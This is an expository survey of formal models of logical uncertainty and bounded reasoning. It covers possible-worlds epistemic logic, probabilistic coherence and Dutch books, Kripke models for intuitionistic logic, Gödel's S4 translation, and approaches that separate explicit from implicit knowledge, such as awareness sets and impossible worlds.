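# Formal Models of Logical Uncertainty and Growing Knowledge in Bounded Reasoners

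## What it means not to know the consequences of one's beliefs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, or about the output of a known computation. For example, a mathematician may accept the usual axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and a programmer may read every line of a program and still have to run it to learn what it prints. The standard formal theories of knowledge and rational belief cannot represent either case. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have been trying to account for them since about 1950, some by changing the logic of knowledge and others by changing the rules for probability.

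A short program can print the $n$th decimal digit of π for any given $n$. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the record for computing π is 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. Nobody knows what the program would print for $n = 10^{100}$, a position more than $10^{85}$ times as far out as the record, even though the program's text completely determines the answer. As Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, people still sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10.

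That attitude resembles uncertainty about a coin toss, but it is resolved differently. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose algorithm an observer knows in full. The observer might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. Or the algorithm might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the observer has not done the calculation. In that case, the observer can find the answer by thinking for long enough, without observing anything further.

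Most real uncertainty mixes empirical and logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe and still be unable to infer most of what will happen. The mixture also matters in science, because an agent tests a hypothesis by comparing its predictions with events. If the agent cannot work out the predictions, it does not know how much credit the hypothesis deserves.

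### Axioms, proofs and arithmetic

To make "follows from" exact, logicians fix a formal language, which consists of a set of symbols and grammar rules that mechanically determine which strings of symbols are sentences. Axioms are sentences accepted without proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"). A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A computer can easily check a proof line by line, but finding one can be much harder.

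The theory that matters most here is Peano arithmetic, which concerns the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, for the successor $S(x)$ of a number (the next one), for addition and for multiplication, besides logical words such as "not" and "for every number". The axioms are few in kind:

- Zero is not the successor of anything, and different numbers have different successors.
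- $x + 0 = x$, and $x + S(y) = S(x + y)$.
- $x \cdot 0 = 0$, and $x \cdot S(y) = x \cdot y + x$.
- Induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that the language can express.

With 1 as shorthand for $S(0)$ and 2 for $S(S(0))$, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes two steps: $S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0))$. The same language can describe the run of any computer program, because numbers can encode the machine's successive states. So "The program prints 7 on input $10^{100}$" is a sentence of arithmetic. If the program prints 7, the record of its run translates into a proof of that sentence. If it prints anything else, the record translates into a refutation. Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic has therefore accepted axioms that determine which digit the program prints, even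 with no idea what that digit is.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, mostly treats knowing as having ruled out the alternatives. The idea of spelling this out with possible worlds goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its usual formal dress is the Kripke model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines as a triple $(W, R, V)$. $W$ is a non-empty set of worlds. $R$ is a relation between worlds, where $wRw'$ means that an agent in $w$ cannot exclude being in $w'$. $V$ lists, for each atomic sentence (one with no logical parts), the worlds at which it is true. The clauses for "not" and "and" are the ordinary ones, and knowledge has this clause:

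$$w \vDash K\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad w' \vDash \varphi \text{ for every } w' \text{ such that } wRw'.$$

In words, the agent knows φ at $w$ when φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible there.

The encyclopedia's example has two atoms: $p$, "there is a hen in the yard", and $q$, "there is a dog in the yard". That gives four worlds: $w_1$ (hen and dog), $w_2$ (hen only), $w_3$ (dog only) and $w_4$ (neither). Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has good hearing. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell $w_1$ and $w_2$ from $w_3$ and $w_4$, but not $w_1$ from $w_2$ or $w_3$ from $w_4$. Suppose $w_2$ is the actual world. Zoe considers $w_1$ and $w_2$ possible. There is a hen in both, so she knows $p$. There is a dog in only one, so she knows neither $q$ nor its negation. She also knows that she knows $p$, because $Kp$ is true at both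 worlds.

A reliable neighbour then tells Zoe that the yard never holds a hen and a dog together. This removes $w_1$ and leaves only $w_2$, where there is no dog, so Zoe knows that there is no dog. She never put the two facts together, because in the model hearing the premise and knowing the conclusion are the same event.

This is harmless in the example of the hens and dogs, but the pattern is general. Suppose an agent knows $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_n$, and $\psi$ follows logically from them.

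1. Pick any world $w'$ that the agent considers possible.
2. By the clause for knowledge, every one of $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_n$ is true at $w'$.
3. The laws of logic hold at every world, so ψ is true at $w'$ as well.
4. Since $w'$ was an arbitrary choice, ψ is true at every world the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows ψ.

If the list of premises is empty, the same steps show that the agent knows every logical truth. This is logical omniscience. These steps require no assumption about $R$, so the most obvious repair, changing the conditions on $R$, does not work. Logicians often vary those conditions to change whether the agent knows only truths, or knows what it knows, but the principle $K(\varphi \to \psi) \to (K\varphi \to K\psi)$ stays valid whatever they choose. A repair has to change what counts as a world, or what $K$ means.

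A model can allow an agent to be ignorant of the $10^{100}$th digit of π by making "the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 7" an atom, true at some worlds and false at others. But the model then treats the digit as a contingent fact, with no connection to the axioms that determine it. Restoring that connection rules out every world with the wrong digit, because such worlds violate the axioms, and the agent can then no longer be ignorant of the digit.

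Hintikka saw the difficulty at once. He wrote that a person who knows $p$ "may fail to see that p entails q", so the entailment alone does not show that the person knows $q$. His remedy was mostly a change of vocabulary. He proposed that someone who knows $p$ and denies its remote consequence $q$ is not inconsistent, but that the denial is "indefensible". Critics objected that this blames a proposition for the agent's limited capacities. A reading that has lasted better takes $K$ to express implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from what the agent knows, whether or not the agent has worked it out. The derivation above is unobjectionable on that reading, but the reading does not account for explicit knowledge, the part the agent has worked out and can use.

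### The same result for probability

Replacing all-or-nothing knowledge with degrees of confidence doesn't solve the problem. People who haven't computed a digit give each possible value a probability of 1/10, but the laws of probability require a probability of 1 for the correct value and 0 for the others, because the digit is already determined by mathematics.

Let $P$ assign each sentence a number between 0 and 1. Yuan calls $P$ coherent if it meets three conditions. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1. Equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. And for any two sentences,

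$$P(B) = P(B \wedge A) + P(B \wedge \neg A).$$

To apply this to arithmetic, give the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and count sentences as equivalent when the axioms prove them so. Now suppose that $A$ implies $B$. Then "B and A" is equivalent to $A$ alone, and the third condition becomes $P(B) = P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A)$. The last term cannot be negative. Hence

$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } P(A) \leq P(B).$$

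The rule that a claim can be no more probable than anything it provably implies is harmless for most purposes, but it rules out uncertainty about the digits of π. Let φ be the claim that some particular digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then arithmetic proves φ, so it also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ", because a conditional with a provable conclusion is itself provable. It follows that $P(1+1=2) \leq P(\varphi)$. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, a perfect Bayesian (an agent whose degrees of belief obey the probability laws exactly) must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation and φ gets probability 0, so a coherent agent can never assign φ a probability of 1/10.

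A theorem that Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman explains the parallel with Kripke models. It shows that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it is true. These structures are possible worlds, and a provable sentence is true in all of them. Coherence therefore allows doubt only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

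The statistician Leonard Savage listed this among the difficulties of his own theory. A person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In a 1967 reply, the philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem entirely general.

An agent also cannot be uncertain about the digits of π while keeping every other rule of probability. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on a discussion site about rationality and AI, illustrates this with an agent that gives probability 1/2 to the $10^{100}$th digit being odd and 1/2 to its being even. One of these claims is false and contradicts the axioms, so together with them it implies every statement, including "I will win a billion dollars". If the agent still respects $P(A) \leq P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, it must give probability at least 1/2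 to winning the billion.

### Losing bets to someone who knows more logic

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the classic argument for coherence, which is based on betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if a sentence is true, at a price in dollars equal to its probability for that sentence. If the agent's probabilities are incoherent, it is open to a Dutch book, a set of such bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever is true.

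Suppose $A$ implies $B$, but the agent has not noticed this and assigns $P(A) = 0.60$ and $P(B) = 0.40$. A bookie sells the agent a ticket on $A$ for 60 cents and buys a ticket on $B$ from the agent for 40 cents, so the agent starts 20 cents down. Amounts in the table are in cents.

| $A$ | $B$ | Agent collects on $A$ | Agent pays out on $B$ | Agent's total, including the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
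| true | true | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| false | true | 0 | 100 | −120 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| true | false | 100 | 0 | +80 |

The agent gains only in the last row, which cannot happen. Because the agent does not know this, it treats the row as possible and considers both bets fair. The bookie needs to know only the implication, not whether $A$ or $B$ is true. Demski and Garrabrant compare logic to a tree that grows from its axioms as a reasoner draws inferences, and observe that anyone who has explored other parts of the tree can make a Dutch book against that reasoner.

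It is somewhat odd to hold this against the agent, though. A bookie who has peeked at a coin can also take money from someone who has not, and nobody concludes that the loser was irrational. The Dutch book argument depends on the bookie having no inside information. In the definition, "whatever is true" covers only the logically possible outcomes, so the definition assumes that everybody already knows which outcomes those are. That is reasonable for an agent with unlimited time, but for a bounded reasoner, one with limited time, memory or number of inference steps, it assumes what is in dispute. For this reason logical induction, a later theory, counts only betting strategies that a bookie could compute efficiently.

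### Why no bounded reasoner can comply

The amount of computation logical omniscience requires depends on the language. In propositional logic, where sentences are built from atoms with "and", "or" and "not", a reasoner can always determine whether a conclusion follows by checking every combination of truth values. With $n$ atoms there are $2^n$ combinations. Zoe's two atoms gave four worlds, but 300 atoms give about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of physical atoms in the observable universe.

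Cleverer methods exist and often work well, but probably none works quickly in every case, because propositional consequence is coNP-complete. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, or time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, which is the usual formal standard for feasible computation. A problem is in coNP when every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For propositional consequence, the certificate is a combination of truth values that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP translates efficiently into this one. A method that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve all of them in polynomial time and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

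First-order logic, the logic of Peano arithmetic, adds "for every" and "there is", and with these additions, more computing time no longer guarantees an answer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. If a conclusion does follow, a program that lists all proofs in order will eventually find its proof. If it does not, the search may run forever, and no general method can determine whether a search still running will ever succeed.

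Demski and Garrabrant object to the standard theories because an idealisation can remove the thing one wanted to understand. The objection seems right here, since a model in which reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs cannot be a first approximation to how one should reason without knowing some of them. Demski and Garrabrant do have some sympathy with the defence that nobody runs an idealisation, and that physicists still learn a good deal from frictionless planes.

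### Two demands on a better model

A better model must let the agent miss some consequences of what it accepts. Letting the agent's knowledge be any set of sentences would achieve this, but the agent could then know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $p$, and it could not be said to reason. The model must therefore also limit how badly the agent can reason and require it to improve as it thinks.

These demands conflict. Requiring an agent to know every one-step consequence of its knowledge amounts to requiring it to know every consequence, because the one-step consequences have one-step consequences of their own, and so on to the end of every proof. In the probabilistic version, excusing the agent from $P(A) \leq P(B)$ until it has proved that $A$ implies $B$ gives no guidance on what its probabilities should be before then. Requiring coherence only in the limit of endless thought is also too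 weak. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program and two claims, that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. An agent could be certain of both claims until the program finishes, correct itself then, and still satisfy the limit condition. A good reasoner would see long before then that the claims exclude each other, and would give them probabilities that sum to no more than 1.

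Mathematicians already do something like this informally. Yuan mentions the guess that a large number $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, which is roughly 0.43 per cent for a number near $10^{100}$. After noticing that the number is odd, one should double the estimate to 0.87 per cent, and after checking that it is not divisible by 3, one should raise the estimate by half, to 1.3 per cent. Each revision comes from reasoning about a number that was already either prime or composite.

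## Kripke models of knowledge that grows in stages

The model of Zoe's yard represents what she knows at one moment, and a different model represents what she knows after her neighbour's remark. In 1965 Saul Kripke published a kind of model in which a single model represents the growth of knowledge. Its points are stages of an investigation, and the relation between them shows which stages could come later. Kripke designed these models for intuitionistic logic, which grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement is true only if some construction proves it.

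On that view, the logical words describe proofs. Johan van Benthem (2009) explains in *The information in intuitionistic logic* that a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one for each part, and a proof of "if A then B" is a method for turning proofs of A into proofs of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of the two, and a proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction. Intuitionists therefore do not accept "$p$ or not $p$" as a general law, because many claims have been neither proved nor refuted. This logic looks promising for someone who has accepted some axioms and is still working out what follows.

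### Stages and forcing

A model is again a triple, $(W, \leq, V)$, but $W$ is now a set of stages, and $s \leq t$ means that the investigation could get from $s$ to $t$. The relation is a partial order, so every stage is reachable from itself, $s \leq t$ and $t \leq u$ imply $s \leq u$, and the investigation cannot leave a stage and later return to it. $V$ gives the stages at which the agent has established each atom. Persistence requires that if the agent has established $p$ at $s$, and $s \leq t$, then it has also established $p$ at $t$. The agent therefore never forgets or retracts anything.

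Logicians write $s \Vdash \varphi$ for "stage $s$ forces φ", a term that Kripke took from Paul Cohen's work in set theory. An atom is forced exactly where $V$ lists it, and the other clauses are:

- $s \Vdash \varphi \wedge \psi$ if and only if $s \Vdash \varphi$ and $s \Vdash \psi$.
- $s \Vdash \varphi \vee \psi$ if and only if $s \Vdash \varphi$ or $s \Vdash \psi$.
- $s \Vdash \varphi \to \psi$ if and only if every $t \geq s$ that forces φ also forces ψ.
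- $s \Vdash \neg\varphi$ if and only if no $t \geq s$ forces φ.

"And" and "or" depend only on the current stage, whereas "if" and "not" depend on every stage that could follow. A stage forces the negation of φ only if the investigation can never reach a proof of φ from there, not merely if the agent lacks one now.

Persistence also holds for compound sentences. If $s$ forces both parts of a conjunction, or at least one part of a disjunction, every later stage forces those parts too. The clauses for "if" and "not" set a condition on all stages from $s$ onwards. If $t$ comes after $s$, these include all stages from $t$ onwards, so the condition still holds at $t$.

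According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, Evert Beth in 1956 and Kripke in 1965 gave semantics for which intuitionistic logic is correct and complete. For Kripke's models, this means that intuitionistic logic proves a sentence exactly when every stage of every model forces it. A single stage that fails to force a sentence therefore shows that the sentence is not a theorem.

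### An open question with two possible endings

A simple example has three stages. At the root $r$, the agent has neither proved nor refuted $p$. From $r$, the investigation can go to $a$, where the agent has proved $p$, or to $b$, where it has refuted $p$. No stages follow $a$ or $b$. $V$ assigns only the stage $a$ to $p$, and the clauses determine everything else.

| Sentence | Forced at $r$? | Forced at $a$? | Forced at $b$? |
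|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | no | yes | no |
| $\neg p$ | no | no | yes |
| $p \vee \neg p$ | no | yes | yes |
| $\neg\neg p$ | no | yes | no |
| $\neg\neg(p \vee \neg p)$ | yes | yes | yes |

The root does not force $p$, because $V$ does not list it there. It does not force $\neg p$ either, because $a$ is a later stage that forces $p$. A stage forces a disjunction only if it forces one of its parts, so the root does not force "$p$ or not $p$". The last row shows that the agent can still rule out a refutation of "$p$ or not $p$", since no stage forces its negation.

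Now let $p$ be the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 7. The axioms of arithmetic determine the answer, so either $a$ or $b$ is a stage that no correct investigation could reach. The agent cannot tell which one, and the model can represent this ignorance with a fork only by including a logically impossible stage.

Removing the impossible stage gives the agent too much knowledge. If the digit is not 7, only $b$ can follow the root. Then no stage forces $p$, so by the clause for negation the root forces $\neg p$ before any calculation. If the digit is 7, only $a$ can follow. The root still does not force $p$, but it forces $\neg\neg p$, since no later stage forces $\neg p$. Van Benthem comments that forcing $\neg\neg p$ comes close to knowing already that $p$ must be true. So if the agent is to be ignorant of a digit, the order has to mean "could become, for all the agent can tell" rather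 than "could really become".

The clause for negation causes another difficulty. Stage $b$ forces $\neg p$ because no later stage forces $p$, and the model does not record a refutation. If an agent runs out of time with $p$ undecided, and the model represents this by a stage with nothing after it, that stage also forces $\neg p$. Van Benthem sympathises with critics who want to separate this case from refutation, and calls it contrived to treat a lack of further verification at an end-point as falsity. The distinction matters especially for a bounded reasoner, which will usually stop with most questions undecided.

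### Gödel's translation and the growth of information

In 1933 Kurt Gödel showed how to express intuitionistic logic inside a classical system. The system is the modal logic S4, which adds to ordinary logic an operator □ that Gödel read as "it is provable that". It has three axioms for the operator:

$$\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi), \qquad \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \qquad \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi.$$

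S4 has a rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. Provability in one fixed formal system obeys a different logic. In a Kripke model for S4, □φ is true at a stage when φ is true there and at every stage reachable from it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kripke models* notes that the relation for S4 is a pre-order, which, unlike a partial order, allows two distinct stages to be reachable from each other.

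Wampler-Doty (2010), in *Evidentialist Logic*, sets out the translation clause by clause. Writing $\varphi^\circ$ for the translation of φ, and ⊥ for a contradiction:

$$p^\circ = \Box p, \qquad \bot^\circ = \bot, \qquad (\varphi \to \psi)^\circ = \Box(\varphi^\circ \to \psi^\circ),$$

$$(\varphi \wedge \psi)^\circ = \varphi^\circ \wedge \psi^\circ, \qquad (\varphi \vee \psi)^\circ = \varphi^\circ \vee \psi^\circ.$$

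Since $\neg\varphi$ abbreviates $\varphi \to \bot$, its translation is equivalent to $\Box\neg\varphi^\circ$. The translation is faithful, meaning that $\varphi$ follows from a set of premises in intuitionistic logic exactly when $\varphi^\circ$ follows from the translated premises in S4.

This explains the failure of "$p$ or not $p$", which becomes $\Box p \vee \Box\neg\Box p$. The formula means that the agent either has established $p$ or has established that it never will. At the root of the three-stage model, neither is true. The classical law still holds in S4 as $\Box p \vee \neg\Box p$, which means only that the agent either has established $p$ or has not.

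van Benthem reads the translation as part of a general logic of information growth, in which □φ means that φ holds at all stages from now on. He keeps the persistence of atoms, so $p \to \Box p$ is a law, and then translates an atom as itself. The modal language can also express things that intuitionistic sentences cannot. An example is ◇φ, "φ may still become true", which is true when some reachable stage makes φ true. In the three-stage model, ◇p is true at the root and false at $b$. Statements of this kind do not persist, because learning can close off a possibility. Apart from some technicalities, the intuitionistic sentences are the ones in the modal language that do persist.

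Van Benthem objects to the common description of S4 here as only a logic of knowledge, because □ also covers the future course of the investigation. At the root, ◇p is true because $p$ may still become true, but □◇p is false because the investigation may reach $b$, where $p$ can no longer become true and the agent's uncertainty has ended. If □ covered only knowledge, this would look like a defect, as if the agent could not see its own uncertainty. He distinguishes factual information, about how the world is, from procedural information, about how the investigation can proceed.

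His example is an investigation with three possible final stages: $p$ and $q$ both true, only $p$ true, or only $q$ true. In the first model, the root leads directly to all three. In the second, the agent reaches the two final stages with $p$ through an intermediate stage, where it has established $p$ but $q$ is still open. The models have the same final stages, but only the first model's root forces $p \to (q \vee \neg q)$. In that model the agent never establishes $p$ without also deciding $q$, whereas the intermediate stage of the second model is a counterexample.

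So the models can represent the order in which an agent settles questions, but not how much work this takes, because a single step may establish one atom or a thousand. Van Benthem considers requiring each step to determine only one atom, which produces a stronger logic. This rule restricts observations, but does not limit how many inferences the agent makes from them.

### No stage leaves out an inference

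A model of bounded reasoning needs stages that can include some premises but omit a conclusion that follows from them. Kripke's clauses rule this out. Suppose a stage $s$ forces both $\varphi$ and $\varphi \to \psi$. By the clause for implication, every stage from $s$ onwards that forces $\varphi$ also forces $\psi$. This includes $s$ itself, so $s$ forces $\psi$, and the agent has already applied modus ponens at $s$. The same argument applies to each later line of a proof, and every stage forces all theorems of intuitionistic logic, so each stage is closed under intuitionistic consequence, however long the proof.

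This prevents the model from representing uncertainty about the digit of π, as it did in the possible-worlds model. The fork allows ignorance only while $p$ is an atom with no connection to arithmetic. If the root forces the axioms and $p$ is the actual arithmetical sentence about the digit, then the root forces either $p$ or $\neg p$, because intuitionists accept every step of the calculation that decides between them. An agent in such a model knows every consequence that has a constructive proof, however difficult, and can miss only those whose proofs need a non-constructive principle such as "$p$ or not $p$".

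The weaker logic does not make the agent's task easier either. Richard Statman showed in 1979 that deciding intuitionistic consequence is PSPACE-complete, even in propositional logic. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size. These problems include everything in coNP, so complying with intuitionistic logic would be at least as hard for the agent as complying with classical logic.

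This closure does not depend on how Kripke presented his models. Van Benthem points out in *Constructive Agents* that the points of the standard canonical model for intuitionistic logic, which logicians use to prove completeness, are deductively closed sets of sentences. A defender can accept this and read forcing, like $K$ before it, as implicit knowledge. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic, Kripke Models and Fitch's Paradox* describes a similar notion of truth, in which something is true when an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, memory and calculating power can verify it.

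The implicit reading is consistent, but a stage then already includes everything the agent could deduce, so any growth must come from something deduction could not supply, such as an observation or a new axiom. The models therefore describe an agent whose evidence grows, but not a mathematician who learns by thinking. The deductive process in logical induction keeps persistence without deductive closure, since it publishes only a finite list of proved sentences each day.

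Persistence is also an idealisation. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a gap. In a Kripke model, a stage at which they counted the theorem as established by Kempe's argument could not lead to one at which they withdrew it. Van Benthem considers learning from errors as striking a talent in rational agents, including mathematicians, as steady growth. Persistence is a reasonable condition for a machine that checks every proof, but it does not fit a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes.

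### Turning a conjecture into an accepted fact

Kripke's models represent the stages an investigation can reach, but their language has no operation for moving to one of those stages. Van Benthem proposes an update $[+\varphi]\psi$, which is true at a stage $s$ when $\psi$ holds at every minimal stage among those from $s$ onwards at which $\varphi$ holds. The agent learns $\varphi$ and as little else as possible. There may be several minimal stages, so the same update can have more than one outcome.

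*From Knowledge to Conjectures* (Vitali 2026) develops a logic around a related operation called "settle". Each world in its models makes some atoms true and others false, and leaves the rest undetermined. One world extends another if it keeps all of the other's assigned values, whether or not it adds more. In one of Vitali's examples, scholars who start from the same evidence about the painting *Salvator Mundi* have made at least seven different attributions, each of which extends that evidence in a different way.

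The characteristic axiom is $\varphi \to \Box\varphi$, where □φ now means that φ holds in every conjectural world accessible from the present one. Established facts therefore carry over into every conjecture, much as they persist in Kripke's stages. Vitali leaves out the S4 axiom $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, since a conjecture may go beyond the facts. With both axioms, φ and □φ would be equivalent, so there would be no difference between a conjecture and a fact.

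To settle $p$, start from the world $r$ that the model designates as reality, where $p$ is undetermined. Let $r^p$ be the least extension of $r$ in which $p$ is true, meaning that every world that extends $r$ and makes $p$ true also extends $r^p$. Settling moves the designation from $r$ to $r^p$ and leaves the rest of the model $M$ alone:

$$(M, r) \vDash [\mathrm{settle}(p)]\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (M, r^p) \vDash \varphi.$$

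The three earlier stages can be treated as worlds, with $p$ undetermined at $r$, true at $a$ and false at $b$. Settling $p$ as true makes $a$ the new reality. World $b$ was an equally good conjecture before, but it now contradicts the facts. Vitali proves that settling an open atom always strictly enlarges the set of determined atoms, and that two compatible settlements give the same result in either order.

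This makes acceptance an explicit step, which it is not in Kripke's language. It also avoids the trouble with negation, because falsity is a separate value at each world. An atom can stay undetermined at a world that no other world extends, so an inquiry can end without an answer.

The operation does not require a reason for settling, though. It applies to the result of a football match and to a community's decision to accept an attribution, and an open atom can be settled as true or as false if the model contains both extensions. An agent could settle on the wrong digit of π without breaking any rule. Vitali's logic also keeps the axiom that carries □ across an implication and the rule that adds □ to any theorem, so settling a conjecture also settles all its logical consequences. Suppose that "the digit is odd" is true in every world where "the digit is 7" is true. Settling that the digit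 is 7 then settles that it is odd in the same step, just as Zoe knew there was no dog the moment her neighbour spoke.

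## Kripke models that separate explicit from implicit knowledge

In all the models so far, an agent that knows the premises also knows every conclusion that follows from them. Since the 1970s, logicians have tried to avoid this by adding something to the Kripke model that represents what the agent has worked out. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four such additions: lists of sentences, awareness sets, algorithms and impossible worlds.

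One example works for all four. Ben adds up the digits of 2,457 and finds that they sum to 18 ($p$). He also accepts that if they sum to 18, then 9 divides 2,457 ($p \to q$), but he has not yet concluded that 9 divides 2,457 ($q$). A standard model with $p$ and $q$ as atoms cannot represent Ben's state, because $q$ is true in every world where $p$ and $p \to q$ are true.

Halpern and Pucella write $W$ for the set of possible worlds and $W'$ for the set of worlds the agent considers possible. For simplicity, $W'$ is the same whichever world the agent is in. In the clauses below, $K\varphi$ means that the agent knows $\varphi$ explicitly.

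### Lists of sentences

The bluntest method gives each world $w$ a list $C(w)$ of the sentences that the agent knows there:

$$(M, w) \vDash K\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \varphi \in C(w).$$

The list of sentences Ben believes contains $p$ and $p \to q$ but not $q$. Any other list would be equally acceptable, and Hector Levesque objected to this in 1984. If every sentence is a separate item, an agent can believe "φ and ψ" without believing "ψ and φ". A modeller could require that any list containing one of these also contain the other. But Rossi (2025) explains in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents* that nothing in the model motivates that requirement over any other, so the modeller would be replacing an arbitrary list of sentences with an arbitrary list of closure rules.

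Kurt Konolige's deduction model (1986) explains what is on the list $C(w)$. The agent starts from a fixed set of sentences and has inference rules, which must be sound but may be incomplete, and $C(w)$ is everything it can derive with those rules. If Ben's rules let him split conjunctions but do not include modus ponens, he never reaches $q$. If they include modus ponens, he knows $q$, along with everything else he could reach by applying his rules repeatedly. An agent in this model can be ignorant for lack of a rule but not for lack of time. That seems wrong for Ben, who can use modus ponens but hasn't done so yet.

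### Awareness sets

In the late 1980s, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern combined a list with the ordinary possible-worlds clause. Each world has a set $A(w)$ of sentences that the agent is aware of, and

$$(M, w) \vDash K\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \varphi \in A(w) \text{ and } (M, w') \vDash \varphi \text{ for every } w' \in W'.$$

The second condition is implicit knowledge, so explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. Ben knows $q$ implicitly because $p$ and $p \to q$, and therefore $q$, are true in every world he considers possible. If $A(w)$ contains $p$ and $p \to q$ but not $q$, he does not know $q$ explicitly.

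It is hard to explain why $q$ should be missing from $A(w)$. Fagin and Halpern deliberately left the meaning of awareness open, and Rossi discusses two natural readings. If awareness means grasping a sentence's concepts, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the atoms in it. If awareness means being able to parse a sentence, an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. On either reading, Ben cannot be aware of "if $p$ then $q$" without being aware of $q$, so he explicitly knows $q$ after all.

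The example still works if awareness means something like "has worked out in the time available". But then $A(w)$ is nearly a list of what Ben knows, and the possible worlds add little. Konolige made a similar objection, that awareness logic had no advantage over a plain list of known sentences.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 that an agent knows what its own procedure can establish. A knowledge algorithm $\mathsf{A}$ takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and

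$$(M, w) \vDash K\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathsf{A}(\varphi) = \text{“Yes”}.$$

The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences true at every world in $W'$, and "No" only for sentences false at some world in $W'$. Suppose Ben's algorithm only looks up sentences he has stored. It returns "Yes" for $p$ and for $p \to q$, and "?" for $q$. If his algorithm also spent a few seconds combining stored sentences, he would know $q$. The two cases differ in computation, which a model of a bounded reasoner should represent.

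Konolige's model is the special case where the algorithm searches for a derivation by fixed rules. Halpern and Pucella give an example from computer security, where analysts commonly assume an eavesdropper who can split up intercepted messages and decrypt them with keys he has, but cannot crack a code. The knowledge algorithm searches for a way to extract message $m$ from the intercepted messages. It returns "Yes" if he has both $m$ encrypted with key $k$ and $k$ itself, but not if he lacks $k$ and has no other way to get $m$.

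However, the approach needs a particular algorithm. Someone who worries that an eavesdropper has read a message usually does not know what method the eavesdropper used, and Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness sets or lists for such cases. The answer "?" is also rather uninformative, because Ben could get it both for a sentence he thinks almost certain and for one he has never considered.

### Impossible worlds

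Hintikka argued in 1975 that some of the worlds an agent considers possible may be logically impossible. As Rossi puts the argument, someone who sets out to prove a theorem must regard its falsehood as a live possibility, or there would be no point in looking for the proof. Veikko Rantala gave the idea its usual form in 1982. $W'$ may include impossible worlds, each with its own list $C(w')$ of sentences that are true there. The clause for knowledge is the ordinary one,

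$$(M, w) \vDash K\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \varphi \text{ is true at every } w' \in W',$$

but at an impossible world φ is true just when it is on the list, whatever the truth values of its parts.

Ben considers two worlds possible. In one, $p$, $p \to q$ and $q$ are all true. The other is logically impossible, and its list of true sentences contains $p$ and $p \to q$ but not $q$. He therefore knows the premises, but he does not know $q$ because it is not true in one of the worlds he considers possible.

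This last feature matters in Halpern and Pucella's example of Alice, who does not know whether a large number $n$ is prime. With impossible worlds, she considers one world where $n$ is prime and one where it is composite, one of which is logically impossible. An awareness model can represent her ignorance with a single world, where $n$ is prime but Alice is not aware of the sentence that says so. In that model, she does not know that $n$ is prime, even though she does not consider it possible that $n$ is composite. Impossible worlds also suit uncertainty about the $10^{100}$th digit of π, with ten worlds, one for each digit, of which nine are impossible.

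It is less clear where the impossible worlds should come from. An early suggestion, Rantala's urn models of 1975, treats "for every number there is a number such that..." as a series of draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. A reader who follows only a few draws may not notice the change, so the world looks possible to them.

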